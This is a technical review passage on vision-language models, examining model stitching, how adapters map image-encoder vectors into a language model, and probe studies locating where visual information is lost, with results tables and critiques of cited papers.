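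To apply the requirement, the researchers make an artificial version of each training photograph. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the source produces almost the same vectors as it does for the photograph. They then train the stitch layer on these artificial images, using the receiver's own response to each one as the target, and test the hybrid on real photographs. If the receiver also responds to each artificial image as it does to the original, the stitch layer learns a map that works on photographs. If the receiver responds to the artificial images as it would to noise, the targets are useless and the hybrid fails. The targets have to come from the receiver because training on the correct labels would hide any disagreement between the networks.

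In the main test, the receiver was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. One source had learned from images in which a few colored pixels revealed the class, and it performed barely above chance without them. Under standard stitching, even this source appeared highly similar to the receiver at late layers. With the backward requirement, its similarity quickly fell to chance, while the similarity of a network that differed from the receiver only in its random starting weights fell much less.

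A second test used a shortcut that neither network had learned. The researchers added class-revealing pixels only to the images used to train the stitch layer, then measured how much the hybrid's agreement with the receiver fell when they swapped the pixels between classes. Standard stitching relied on the pixels. The new method greatly reduced this reliance, often almost to zero.

The backward requirement also revealed differences between ordinary classifiers and those trained to resist adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. Standard stitching had suggested that the two kinds of classifier were similar.

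Athanasiadis and colleagues note that they tested only image classifiers and that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check the scores against. Another limitation is that the artificial images start as noise, so two networks could disagree about them and still process ordinary photographs in much the same way. The method is good at exposing false matches, but a low score does not prove that two networks rely on different information in normal use.

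### Stitching large pretrained encoders

These experiments mostly involve small networks that learned the same task. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched encoders of the kind found in vision-language models: CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DINOv3. Their main test was to classify satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. Their stitch layer was a two-layer perceptron, the same type of network as LLaVA-1.5's adapter.

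They compared three ways to train the stitching layer. Layer feature matching compares the stitched vectors directly with the receiver's own vectors at the cut. Final feature matching runs the stitched vectors through the rest of the receiver and compares the result with the receiver's normal final output. Task loss training uses only the correct labels. Layer feature matching left very small differences at the cut, but the receiver's remaining layers could amplify them into large differences in the final output. The table gives the accuracy with DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP 2 as the receiver, both with 24 layers.

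| Training of the stitch layer | Cut at layer 2 | Cut at layer 10 | Cut at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| Layer matching, then task loss | 33.1% | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| Final matching, then task loss | 51.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% |

At layer 2, the same two networks and the same type of stitch layer scored 25.1 or 51.7 percent depending only on the training method. Mai and colleagues suggest that training on task loss works poorly there because the error signal has to travel back through all the receiver's later layers before it reaches the stitch layer. Balogh and Jelasity argue that a failure when training on the task can still be evidence that two networks are dissimilar, because the method is forgiving. But the low score here came from the training, since a better procedure doubled it.

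Successful stitches are ambiguous too. The stitched network scored 71.8 percent, while a linear classifier on the final output of the original encoders scored 46.7 percent for DINOv2 and 53.5 percent for SigLIP 2. The gain could come from combining the two encoders or from the stitch layer, which was trained on satellite images. Mai and colleagues separated these explanations with a self-stitch control. They inserted the same kind of stitch layer at the same point in a single encoder and trained it in the same way. These controls are the diagonal entries in the table of results for layer 22.

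| Source | DINOv2 as receiver | SigLIP 2 as receiver | CLIP as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.9% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 72.2% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| CLIP | 64.0% | 62.9% | 60.7% |

SigLIP 2 stitched to itself scored 68.9 percent, so most of the apparent gain came from the stitch layer. The best combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 beat the better of their two controls by 2.3 points. The hybrid got 163 images right that the control got wrong, and got 126 wrong that the control got right, a net gain of 37 images out of 1,612. At the same layer, the best combination was ahead by 1.6 points on a test of animal species and by 1.2 points on a test of aircraft models. The gains were small but positive on all three tests.

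Mai and colleagues conclude that the hybrids combine complementary strengths of the two encoders. If so, the gain is evidence that the encoders differ, since a source with exactly the same information as the receiver would add nothing. Successful stitching here shows that one encoder's later layers can process the other's vectors, but not that both encoders represent the same things.

The table also shows that the source matters much more than the receiver at this depth. When CLIP is the source, every score is 64 percent or lower, whereas DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 both reach 71.9 percent as sources when CLIP is the receiver. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP's layers may discard details that a stronger receiver cannot recover. The late cut probably contributes too, because the hybrid keeps only the receiver's last layers.

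One result is evidence that class clusters don't explain everything. The researchers trained a stitch layer at layer 22 by final matching on LLaVA-1.5's general training images, without labels for the later tests. They then trained only a linear classifier on the hybrid's output. With DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP 2, the hybrid scored 53.8 percent on satellite images, compared with 54.7 percent when the stitch layer was trained on satellite images. The stitch layer trained on general images could not have been fitted to the 62 satellite-image classes, so it must have captured a more general relation between the two encoders' vectors.

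### Transferring specific features between language models

A more informative test is whether a stitch layer carries particular features to the right place in the other network. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this with pairs of language models from the same family, such as the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They trained two affine maps together, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back, to reproduce the vectors of each map's target model on ordinary text. An extra loss term encouraged each map to undo the other.

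The hybrid models worked but lost some quality. Stitching from the smaller Gemma to the larger raised the prediction error by 39 percent compared with the larger model alone, and stitching from the larger to the smaller raised it by 8 percent compared with the smaller model alone. The researchers then used the maps to move tools from one model to another. They trained probes to classify text using the vectors of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, mapped a 160-million-parameter Pythia model's vectors into the smaller model's space, and applied the same probes without retraining. Averaged over eight datasets, the probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

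They also transferred steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behavior when added to its internal vectors. Vectors that made one Gemma model answer in a given language often had the same effect in the other, but success differed sharply by language, with some transferring well and others poorly. Vectors for more general formatting instructions transferred less well.

The maps were trained only to reproduce vectors on general text, so they could not have lined up a particular probe's categories in advance. Successful transfer is therefore better evidence of shared features than a high overall score, and it shows which ones are shared. But the models in each pair had the same training data and split text into the same word pieces, while an image encoder and a language model have neither in common.

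### What a working adapter tells an auditor

A working adapter in a system like LLaVA is weak evidence that the encoder and the backbone represent the same things. In LLaVA's first training stage, the adapter learns from correct captions, much as a stitch layer learns from correct labels. It may learn to produce visual tokens that lead the backbone to the right words without resembling any vectors the backbone normally processes. LLaVA-1.5's adapter is also more flexible than the affine maps used in most of these studies. None of the stitching experiments above joined an image encoder to a language model, so this conclusion is a cautious extrapolation.

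Captioning requires more information than choosing among ten class labels. If a system correctly describes the objects, colors and positions in many new pictures, a handful of clusters cannot explain its success, so the encoder must have supplied a good deal of detail. This is evidence that the detail reached the backbone, but it doesn't show whether the backbone represents a red cup in a picture the same way it represents the words "red cup".

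The stricter forms of stitching are hard to apply here because direct matching and the backward requirement both need the receiver's own response to the same input, and Vicuna cannot process an image by itself. An auditor could give Vicuna a written description of the image instead, but the comparison would then depend on what the description mentioned.

Two of the controls are easier to adapt. An auditor with enough computing power can train the same adapter on an untrained encoder and see how much of the score remains. The auditor can also separate cues that usually occur together, as Smith and colleagues did with color and shape. Suppose that in most of a system's training charts the tallest bar is also the darkest. The system could answer many questions about height correctly even if its encoder registered only darkness. If the auditor makes a short bar the darkest and the system calls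 it the tallest, its earlier correct answers are not evidence that it used the bars' heights.

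## What does the adapter contribute?

Researchers have given two accounts of how an adapter makes an encoder's vectors usable to a language model. On the translation account, the adapter turns each image patch into something like a word, so that a patch showing a dog produces a vector close to those the language model uses for "dog". On the range account, the adapter only moves the encoder's vectors into a range of values that the language model can process, and the model's own layers then identify what the vectors depict.

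Suppose a system calls a fox a dog. If the adapter translates, it may have placed the fox patches near the wrong word. If it only shifts and rescales vectors, it is unlikely to cause such a specific confusion, and the error more likely comes from the encoder or the backbone.

### Early evidence from frozen models

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple adapter. They connected image encoders to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, by training a single linear map on image captions while keeping the encoders and GPT-J frozen. They took the map's success as a sign that the encoders and GPT-J organize concepts in similar ways. Successfully stitching networks together is weak evidence for that, but their comparison of encoders is still informative.

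The encoders differed in how much language their training involved. CLIP learned from full captions, NF-ResNet50 from category labels, and BEIT from images alone, by filling in hidden parts. The caption score in the table, CIDEr, rewards informative words that also appear in captions written by people. For the question score, the model first received four worked examples. The blind baseline is the language model's score without any image.

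| Encoder | Caption score | Question score | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet50 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 31.7 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | 4.8 | 37.4 | 0.4% |
| None (blind baseline) | – | 37.0 | – |

With CLIP, the linear map scored higher on these captions than a comparison system whose encoder and language model were also tuned (47.5). The question-answering scores are much weaker evidence, because CLIP gained only about 3 points over the blind baseline, and GPT-J did worse with BEIT's visual tokens than with no image.

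When a caption based on BEIT's vectors named the wrong animal, that animal shared about 62 percent of its listed properties with the right one, similar to the figures for CLIP and NF-ResNet50. Merullo and colleagues concluded that BEIT's vectors convey coarse properties, such as living in water, but mostly not exact categories.

Two checks suggest that the encoder, not the linear map, was responsible for this. Classifiers trained directly on BEIT's vectors also tended to do worse on fine categories than classifiers trained on the other encoders' vectors. And with a version of BEIT that had extra training in image classification, the same kind of linear map reached a caption score of 51.0. However, the comparison did not control for the number of vectors per image, which ranged from 2 to 196 across the encoders.

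Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, used the BEIT system to find out where the translation happens. For each vector the adapter produced from 1,000 photographs, they looked up the five nearest entries in GPT-J's vocabulary and scored how well those words fitted the picture. The words scored 19.17 on average, about the same as words looked up for random vectors (19.22) and well below nouns from human captions (27.89), so by this measure the adapter did no translation.

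They then looked for the translation inside GPT-J, which has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each in the part they studied. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running representation, which makes some next words more likely and others less. To find the neurons behind a word in a caption, the researchers computed

g = z × ∂y/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activation on an image patch and y is the model's score for the word. The derivative ∂y/∂z measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in the activation, so g roughly estimates how much the score would drop if the activation were zero. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in pictures and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

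Ablation, or disabling parts of a network to see what changes, supported the estimates. Disabling the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4 percent of the total, cut the probability of the caption word by 80 percent on average. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect.

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation happens inside the language model. The ablation shows that GPT-J's neurons are necessary for the caption, but a written sentence about horses would also need neurons that promote the word "horses". The argument therefore depends on the first test, which compared the adapter's output only with isolated vocabulary entries. That test would have missed a resemblance to anything else in the language model.

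### Comparing visual tokens with text inside the backbone

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, extended the comparison to every layer. They used a linear adapter to connect a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then examined the visual tokens with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rebuild a vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something people can describe. Other researchers had trained the autoencoders on Gemma's text vectors, and the autoencoders still fitted the model because Gemma stayed frozen.

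If a visual token resembles the text vectors at some layer, that layer's autoencoder should rebuild it accurately from few features, and the descriptions of the strongest features should match the picture. The researchers had GPT-4o check the descriptions on 1,000 examples. Reconstruction accuracy, the number of features used, and the match between descriptions and pictures all settled at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that visual tokens align with the language model's features only in the middle and later layers, which favors the range account.

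Krojer and colleagues came to a different conclusion with LatentLens, which compares visual tokens with a language model's vectors for words in context instead of with vocabulary entries. A vocabulary entry has a single vector, so "stories" has the same vector whether it refers to novels or to the floors of a building. After a few layers, the model's vector for the word also reflects the rest of the sentence.

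The researchers run about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through the language model alone and store vectors for the words at eight layers. For each visual token, they find the five stored vectors closest to it in direction. GPT-5 then receives the image, with the patch marked, and judges whether any of the five words fits. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 84 percent of the 1,020 cases checked.

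Averaged over 15 systems and all the layers tested, 68 percent of visual tokens were interpretable in this sense. Comparing the tokens with the model's input vocabulary gave 32 percent, and the logit lens, an older method that converts an internal vector into predictions of the next word, gave 24 percent. The judge was fairly lenient, since it accepted loosely related words and words for things elsewhere in the picture. But an adapter trained for only 100 steps scored about 12 percent under the same rules, so leniency explains only a small part of the result.

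In the nine systems with frozen backbones, most visual tokens were interpretable before any layer of the backbone had processed them. The adapter must therefore have placed them near related words, using information from the encoder. The result held even with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. In a separate test, replacing the three-layer adapter with a linear one changed the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.2 points.

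Visual tokens entering the backbone were usually most similar to stored vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. This may explain the two earlier results. Schwettmann and colleagues compared visual tokens with vocabulary entries, which contain no context. Venhoff and colleagues compared the tokens at each layer with text features from the same layer. A visual token that resembles middle-layer text from the start would fit an early layer's autoencoder badly and a later one well, even if the backbone hardly changed it. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens change very little from layer to layer, although they did not test the Gemma system.

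Their other experiments limit what can be concluded from the matching words. Two adapters that differed only in their random seed shared an average of 2.5 of the five nearest words for a patch, though the rest were similar in meaning. The training task mattered far more. When the researchers trained an adapter to answer only "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72 to 38 percent, and the matches were mostly generic words such as "upper" and "background". Adapters seem to produce word-like vectors because they learn from captions, and other tasks may not require such vectors.

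Off-the-shelf systems gave less consistent results. Molmo-7B-D averaged 86 percent, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B reached only 33 to 35 percent. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the largest drops to a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. After they rescaled the vectors to remove this effect, the affected models stayed at roughly 50 to 80 percent across layers.

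Krojer and colleagues did not test whether these resemblances affect a system's answers. A visual token can lie close to "dog" without the backbone using that closeness to produce the word.

### How much training an adapter needs

Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for the range account in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*. Using LLaVA-1.5's two-stage training, they varied how many of the first stage's 558,000 captioned images the adapter trained on, kept the joint second stage the same, and averaged scores on 16 tests.

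With a 1.4-billion-parameter backbone, skipping the first stage gave an average of 30.9. Using 10 percent of the pairs raised it to 37.1, 20 percent to 37.7, and the full set to 38.2, so a tenth of the data produced about 85 percent of the gain. Gröger and colleagues argue that an adapter learning precise links between images and words would need more data, so the first stage must be aligning them only coarsely.

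Krojer and colleagues' results with frozen systems weaken this argument. In one system, 67 percent of the visual tokens were interpretable in the first layers after training on only 8,000 captions. Some form of translation can evidently emerge from little data too, so early saturation is consistent with both accounts.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether two trained adapters could be averaged weight by weight:

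W(α) = (1 − α) W₁ + α W₂

W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two adapters, and α sets the mixture, with 0.5 giving a plain average. When the adapters started from the same random weights but trained on different captions, every mixture scored better on average than either adapter alone. When they trained on the same captions from different random starts, the plain average had a caption score of 0.7, compared with about 80 for each of the original adapters.

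The researchers take the first result as evidence that many different adapters work equally well. The second result doesn't show that adapters from different starts treat images differently. The random start influences which of an adapter's hidden units takes on which role, so two adapters could compute exactly the same function with their units in a different order. Averaging the two adapters would then mix unrelated units.

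### An adapter built without captions

If the adapter only has to move vectors into the right range, it should be possible to calculate one without captions. Gröger and colleagues did this with a method called PORTAL. It uses the encoder's vectors for about 1,000 unlabeled photographs and the language model's table of word embeddings, and takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

For each of the two sets of vectors, the method computes the mean and the 512 principal directions, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. It also computes the spread, or standard deviation, along each direction. The adapter then applies

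W x + b, with W = V(t) · diag(σ(t) / σ(s)) · V(s)ᵀ and b = μ(t) − W μ(s)

The vector x comes from the encoder, s marks the encoder's statistics, and t marks those of the word embeddings. The mean is μ, the columns of V are the principal directions, and σ contains the spreads along them. The factors of W apply from right to left. V(s)ᵀ measures the vector along the encoder's principal directions, the diagonal matrix rescales each measurement, and V(t) rebuilds a vector along the principal directions of the word embeddings. Adding b centers the results on the average word embedding. The nonlinear step of an ordinary LLaVA adapter follows.

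Suppose the encoder's vectors have a spread of 4 along their strongest direction, and the word embeddings have a spread of 0.02 along theirs. A patch 6 units above the encoder's mean, or 1.5 times the spread, ends up 0.03 units above the mean of the word embeddings, which is also 1.5 times their spread.

The method pairs the directions only by rank, matching the strongest with the strongest and so on. If images varied most in brightness and words varied most in frequency, the adapter would map brightness to word frequency. No step links pictures of dogs to the word "dog", so the adapter could translate images into the right words only by luck.

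Gröger and colleagues then put each system through the same second stage of joint training. The table compares average scores on the 16 tests for three starting adapters: one trained on captions, a random one and the calculated one. The last column covers only the four tests that involve documents, charts and other text in images, and gives the calculated adapter's score as a percentage of the caption-trained adapter's.

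| Backbone and encoder | Trained | Random | Calculated | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, CLIP | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 96.6% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, SigLIP | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 97.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, CLIP | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 103.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, CLIP | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 112.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CLIP | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 92.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CLIP | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 121.1% |
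| OLMo 2 1B, CLIP | 43.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 92.9% |

The calculated adapter beat the trained one in three of the seven systems and reached at least 96 percent of its score in the others. Its clearest weakness was text in images. With Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the score on questions about scanned documents fell from 23.0 to 18.9. Gröger and colleagues suspect that means and spreads don't capture the fine arrangement of characters, which an adapter can learn from captions. But the calculated adapter did better than the trained one on these tests with both LLaMA models and the smallest Qwen.

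### What joint training hides

All of these scores were measured after the second stage, when the backbone had also been trained on images. The backbone may have learned to interpret vectors it couldn't use at first, and the adapter had 665,000 more examples from which to learn a translation.

A random adapter translates nothing, yet in three of the seven systems the second stage brought it within half a point of the adapter trained on captions. These experiments therefore measure how good a starting point each adapter provides, not what it does in the finished system. Testing the calculated adapter with a frozen backbone would test the range account more directly.

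A smaller experiment has the same limitation. Gröger and colleagues built versions of the calculated adapter that matched the statistics of text vectors after the fourth or eighth layer of LLaMA 3.1 8B, closer to where LatentLens finds the best matches. These versions averaged 52.3 and 52.0, compared with 52.5 for the version based on input embeddings. A good starting point apparently doesn't have to produce vectors like those in the middle layers, although trained adapters often end up doing so.

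The two accounts may each be right about different systems. A frozen backbone can't adjust to unfamiliar vectors, so the adapter has to produce vectors the backbone can already use. When the adapter is trained on captions, these vectors tend to resemble words in context. If the backbone is trained too, the adapter only has to place its vectors roughly at first, and the two modules can divide the remaining work in many ways. The visual tokens may still end up resembling words. When Krojer and colleagues trained the backbone along with the adapter, the share of interpretable tokens rose by 5.5 points. If a jointly trained system like LLaVA mistakes a fox for a dog, we can't tell from either account whether the adapter or the backbone is at fault.

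### Measuring what the adapter loses

An adapter can also lose details, whether or not it translates. Li and colleagues measured this in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their first method tests whether images that are similar before the adapter are still similar after it:

overlap(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

N_before(x, k) is the set of the k images whose encoder vectors are closest to those of image x, and N_after(x, k) is the same set computed from the adapter's output. The overlap is the number of images in both sets divided by k. Suppose the three nearest neighbors of a gull photograph are two other gulls and a tern before the adapter, and the same two gulls and a pigeon after it. The sets share two of three images, so the overlap is 0.67.

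To test whether a change in neighbors did any harm, the researchers used photographs of 200 bird species and measured how often a photograph's five nearest neighbors included another photograph of the same species.

| System | Average overlap | Same species found, before adapter | Same species found, after adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
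| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.7% | 26.4% |

In LLaVA and Idefics2, the adapter changed more than half of the neighbors, and the search for birds of the same species succeeded less often. In Qwen2.5-VL, it changed almost all of them, but the search succeeded more than twice as often. Li and colleagues suspect that the encoder's continued training and the merging of patches explain this, because the encoder's output no longer had to be well organized as long as the adapter's was.

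Low neighbor overlap shows that an adapter has rearranged the vectors, but not that it has lost information. An adapter that stretched one direction a hundredfold would change most neighbors, yet dividing by a hundred along that direction would undo the change. High overlap doesn't guarantee that information was preserved, because two pictures of the same chart with slightly different bar heights can remain neighbors even after the vectors have lost the difference in height.

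The second method, which Li and colleagues also applied to LLaVA's wrong answer of "18", measures how badly a trained network f rebuilds the encoder's vector for each patch p:

error(x, p) = ‖ E(x)_p − f(A(E(x)))_p ‖²

On photographs from COCO, the average reconstruction error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's captions scored 87.0 for the quarter of the images with the smallest errors and 74.0 for the quarter with the largest. The gap was wider for Idefics2, at 66.1 versus 40.8, while Qwen2.5-VL showed almost none. Crowded pictures may be harder both to reconstruct and to describe, which could explain part of these gaps.

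A test using questions about photographs taken by blind people partly addresses this, because the dataset marks the region of each photograph that contains the answer. In LLaVA, larger errors inside that region were associated with more wrong answers, but larger errors elsewhere were not. If crowded pictures fully explained the wrong answers, errors outside the region should have been associated with them too. In Idefics2, however, errors anywhere in the picture were associated with wrong answers, and in Qwen2.5-VL the researchers found no clear relationship.

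The error also depends heavily on the rebuilding network. For LLaVA's adapter, a perceptron with 27 million parameters had an average error of 0.050 on these photographs, while a transformer with 40 million parameters had an error of 0.237. The adapter's output was the same in both cases, so most of the transformer's error came from the transformer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate losses in the adapter from the limits of the rebuilding network. Only accurate rebuilding is conclusive, since it shows that the detail survived the adapter.

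## Did the needed information reach the language model?

A system can answer wrongly even when the adapter has preserved the needed detail, because the backbone may not use it. Researchers check how far the information gets by trying to predict the correct answer from the vectors at each boundary between modules and comparing the results with the system's answers.

Suppose a model is asked which of two bars in a chart is taller. A researcher trains three probes to pick the taller bar, one on the encoder's vectors, one on the visual tokens and one on vectors inside the backbone, and tests them on new charts. If the probes are right 95, 94 and 92 percent of the time but the written answers are right only 60 percent of the time, the backbone seems to have received the information but not used it. If the probes score 95, 61 and 60 percent, the adapter is the most likely source of the failure.

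Researchers also need to compare the written score with the blind baseline, which is the system's score when a blank image replaces the real one. A system that scores 60 percent with the chart and 59 percent without it gains almost nothing from the chart.

### Four encoders with the same language model

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to four systems that used the same language model, Vicuna. Their vision encoders were DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The systems' developers had trained only the adapters.

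The researchers chose six tasks that people can solve just by looking. Three involve matching a marked point in one picture to one of four marked points in a second. The match may be the same spot in the same scene (low-level matching), the same part of a similar object (semantic correspondence), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). The other three tasks are to identify which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, and which picture in a set shows a different object from the rest.

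For the matching tasks, the readout compares the encoder's vectors at the marked points and picks the option whose vector is closest in direction to the reference point's. The style and odd-one-out tasks use similar comparisons. Only the depth task needs a trained readout, which predicts how far away each part of the picture is. The table gives the results for DINOv2.

| Task | Encoder readout | Written answers | Blind baseline | Guessing |
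|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Object affordance | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Depth | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Odd one out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 32.5% |

All four encoders did better than the systems built on them. On average, the systems were 45 points less accurate on low-level matching and 22 points less accurate on depth. Fu and colleagues saw similar drops in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had also trained the encoders for use in those systems.

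DINOv2 had the best readout in five of the six tasks, but the system built on it did not write the best answers in any of them. Fu and colleagues therefore warn against ranking encoders by how well complete systems perform. The order of the systems also means little when all of them are close to guessing. On object affordance, for example, their written answers scored only from 14.7 to 17.8 percent.

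The systems also chose the letters A, B, C and D in similar proportions with and without a picture. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems inherit the language model's biases. Such a bias can push a score below chance if the favored letter is seldom correct. A system could still be using the picture, though, if it chose "A" equally often but for different questions. With DINOv2, low-level matching was worse when the picture was included, so the picture may have influenced the answers without improving them.

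### Three follow-up experiments

To check whether the information was lost after the encoder, Fu and colleagues applied the same readouts to the image patches' vectors after the adapter and throughout the backbone. The scores mostly stayed about the same. The clearest drops came in the backbone's last layer, where DINOv2's scores on object affordance and art style fell sharply. They suspect that this layer mainly serves to produce the next word. With the ImageNet encoder, the art style readout scored even higher late in the backbone than at the encoder, yet the system's written answers were only 53 percent correct.

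They next tested whether the wording of the questions was the problem. They placed 1, 5 or 10 trainable vectors before the question and trained only these vectors on 1,000 examples. This could let the system learn what the task is without changing any module. The gains were small and leveled off after one to five vectors.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately, with 5,000 examples for each task and 16.7 million trainable parameters in each case. Tuning the language model helped most on most tasks, though the improvement on the odd-one-out task was less marked. In the matching tasks, the tuned model paid more attention to the marked points. (Attention is the mechanism by which one position in the sequence takes in information from others.)

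Tuning the language model also reduced the letter bias. Fu and colleagues measured the bias with the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) is the share of questions for which the system chose answer a, and q(a) is the share for which a was correct. If each of four letters is correct equally often and the system always chooses "A", the distance is ½ (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75. On low-level matching, the distance was 0.494 before tuning, 0.500 after tuning the encoder, 0.364 after tuning the adapter and 0.121 after tuning the language model. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model's limited use of visual information is the bottleneck.

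### Probes for recognition, counting and position

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the outputs of the encoder, the adapter and the backbone, after averaging each output's vectors over all positions. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Their blind baseline was the original Vicuna, given no picture.

| Task | Encoder probe | Adapter probe | Backbone probe | Written answers | Blind Vicuna |
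|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 8.7% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | – |
| Relative position | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25.6% |

For dog breeds and birds, accuracy fell 3 to 5 points at the adapter and more than 50 at the backbone. A larger backbone made the second drop smaller. In LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0 percent in the 7-billion-parameter version to 49.4 percent in the 34-billion-parameter version, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed at about 90 percent. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the joint training caused the drop at the backbone, because only 0.17 percent of LLaVA-1.5's examples in that stage concerned dog breeds.

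These results can be reconciled with those of Fu and colleagues, who could still read the answers deep inside the backbone. Chandhok and colleagues averaged all positions at the backbone's output, while Fu and colleagues compared individual patches layer by layer and saw their clearest losses at the end. Information can survive through most of the backbone and still be hard to find in an average of its final vectors.

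### Giving the backbone the missing information as text

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tested the backbone by giving it the correct information in words. They made scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, each with its own combination of color and shape. They then asked Llama 3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B about the number of points and their positions, distances, extremes and averages.

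Probes recovered every point's coordinates from all three encoders with 100 percent accuracy, even for positions missing from the probes' training data and when the system answered wrongly. Yet the systems often failed to list the coordinates. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 91 percent on the simplest plots to 20 percent on the most crowded, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 60 to 20 percent, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect. Consistent with this difference, the accuracy of probes inside the backbones dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision but remained fairly high in InternVL3.

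The researchers then had the models answer the questions starting from a list of coordinates, either the model's own or the correct one. Correct lists substantially improved the answers of Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, while the models' own lists helped little or made the answers worse. The benefit therefore came from the correct numbers, not from working through a list. The improvement also suggests that the backbones could do much of the arithmetic once they had them. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main fault lies in how information passes from the encoder to the language model.

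Supplying the correct coordinates as text made performance worse on every task that asked about overall patterns in up to 128 points, such as whether two quantities are correlated. A long list of numbers is a poor replacement for a picture, so a language model that fails with supplied text might still succeed with good visual tokens.

All three studies found more information in the encoder than the written answers used, but they disagree about where that information becomes hard to read. Part of the disagreement may arise because they looked for different facts. A vector can be precise enough to pick the most similar of four points but not to recover exact coordinates.

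### When a probe misses information

Relative position is the exception in Chandhok and colleagues' results, because the written answers scored higher than the encoder probe. The gap was wider with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, where the written answers scored 74.0 percent and the probe 50.5. The researchers conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that the backbone partly compensates for the loss.

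However, the backbone receives the picture only through the encoder. For any fact z about an image x,

I(z; E(x)) ≥ I(z; A(E(x)))

where I measures how much a set of vectors reduces uncertainty about z. The adapter can preserve or lose information about the image but cannot create any. The same holds for the backbone, except that it can also guess from the wording of the question, and blind Vicuna's score of 25.6 percent shows that guessing hardly helped. The encoder's vectors must therefore have contained the information behind the correct answers, and the probe missed it.

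Averaging over all patches may have blurred the objects' positions. The probe may also not have been given the question, and whether "left" or "right" is correct depends on which of the two objects the question is about. A probe given only the picture could distinguish a side-by-side arrangement from a vertical one, but it would have to guess the direction and would score about 50 percent. A low score therefore shows only that this kind of probe could not find the answer.

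### Advantages that a probe has over the backbone

A high probe score can also mislead, because a probe may be able to read a fact that isn't in a form the next module can use. Suppose the height of a bar changes one number in a visual token by 0.001, while the other numbers vary by 0.5 from picture to picture. A probe trained to find the height can multiply that number by 1,000, but a frozen backbone has fixed weights and may not respond to such a small change.

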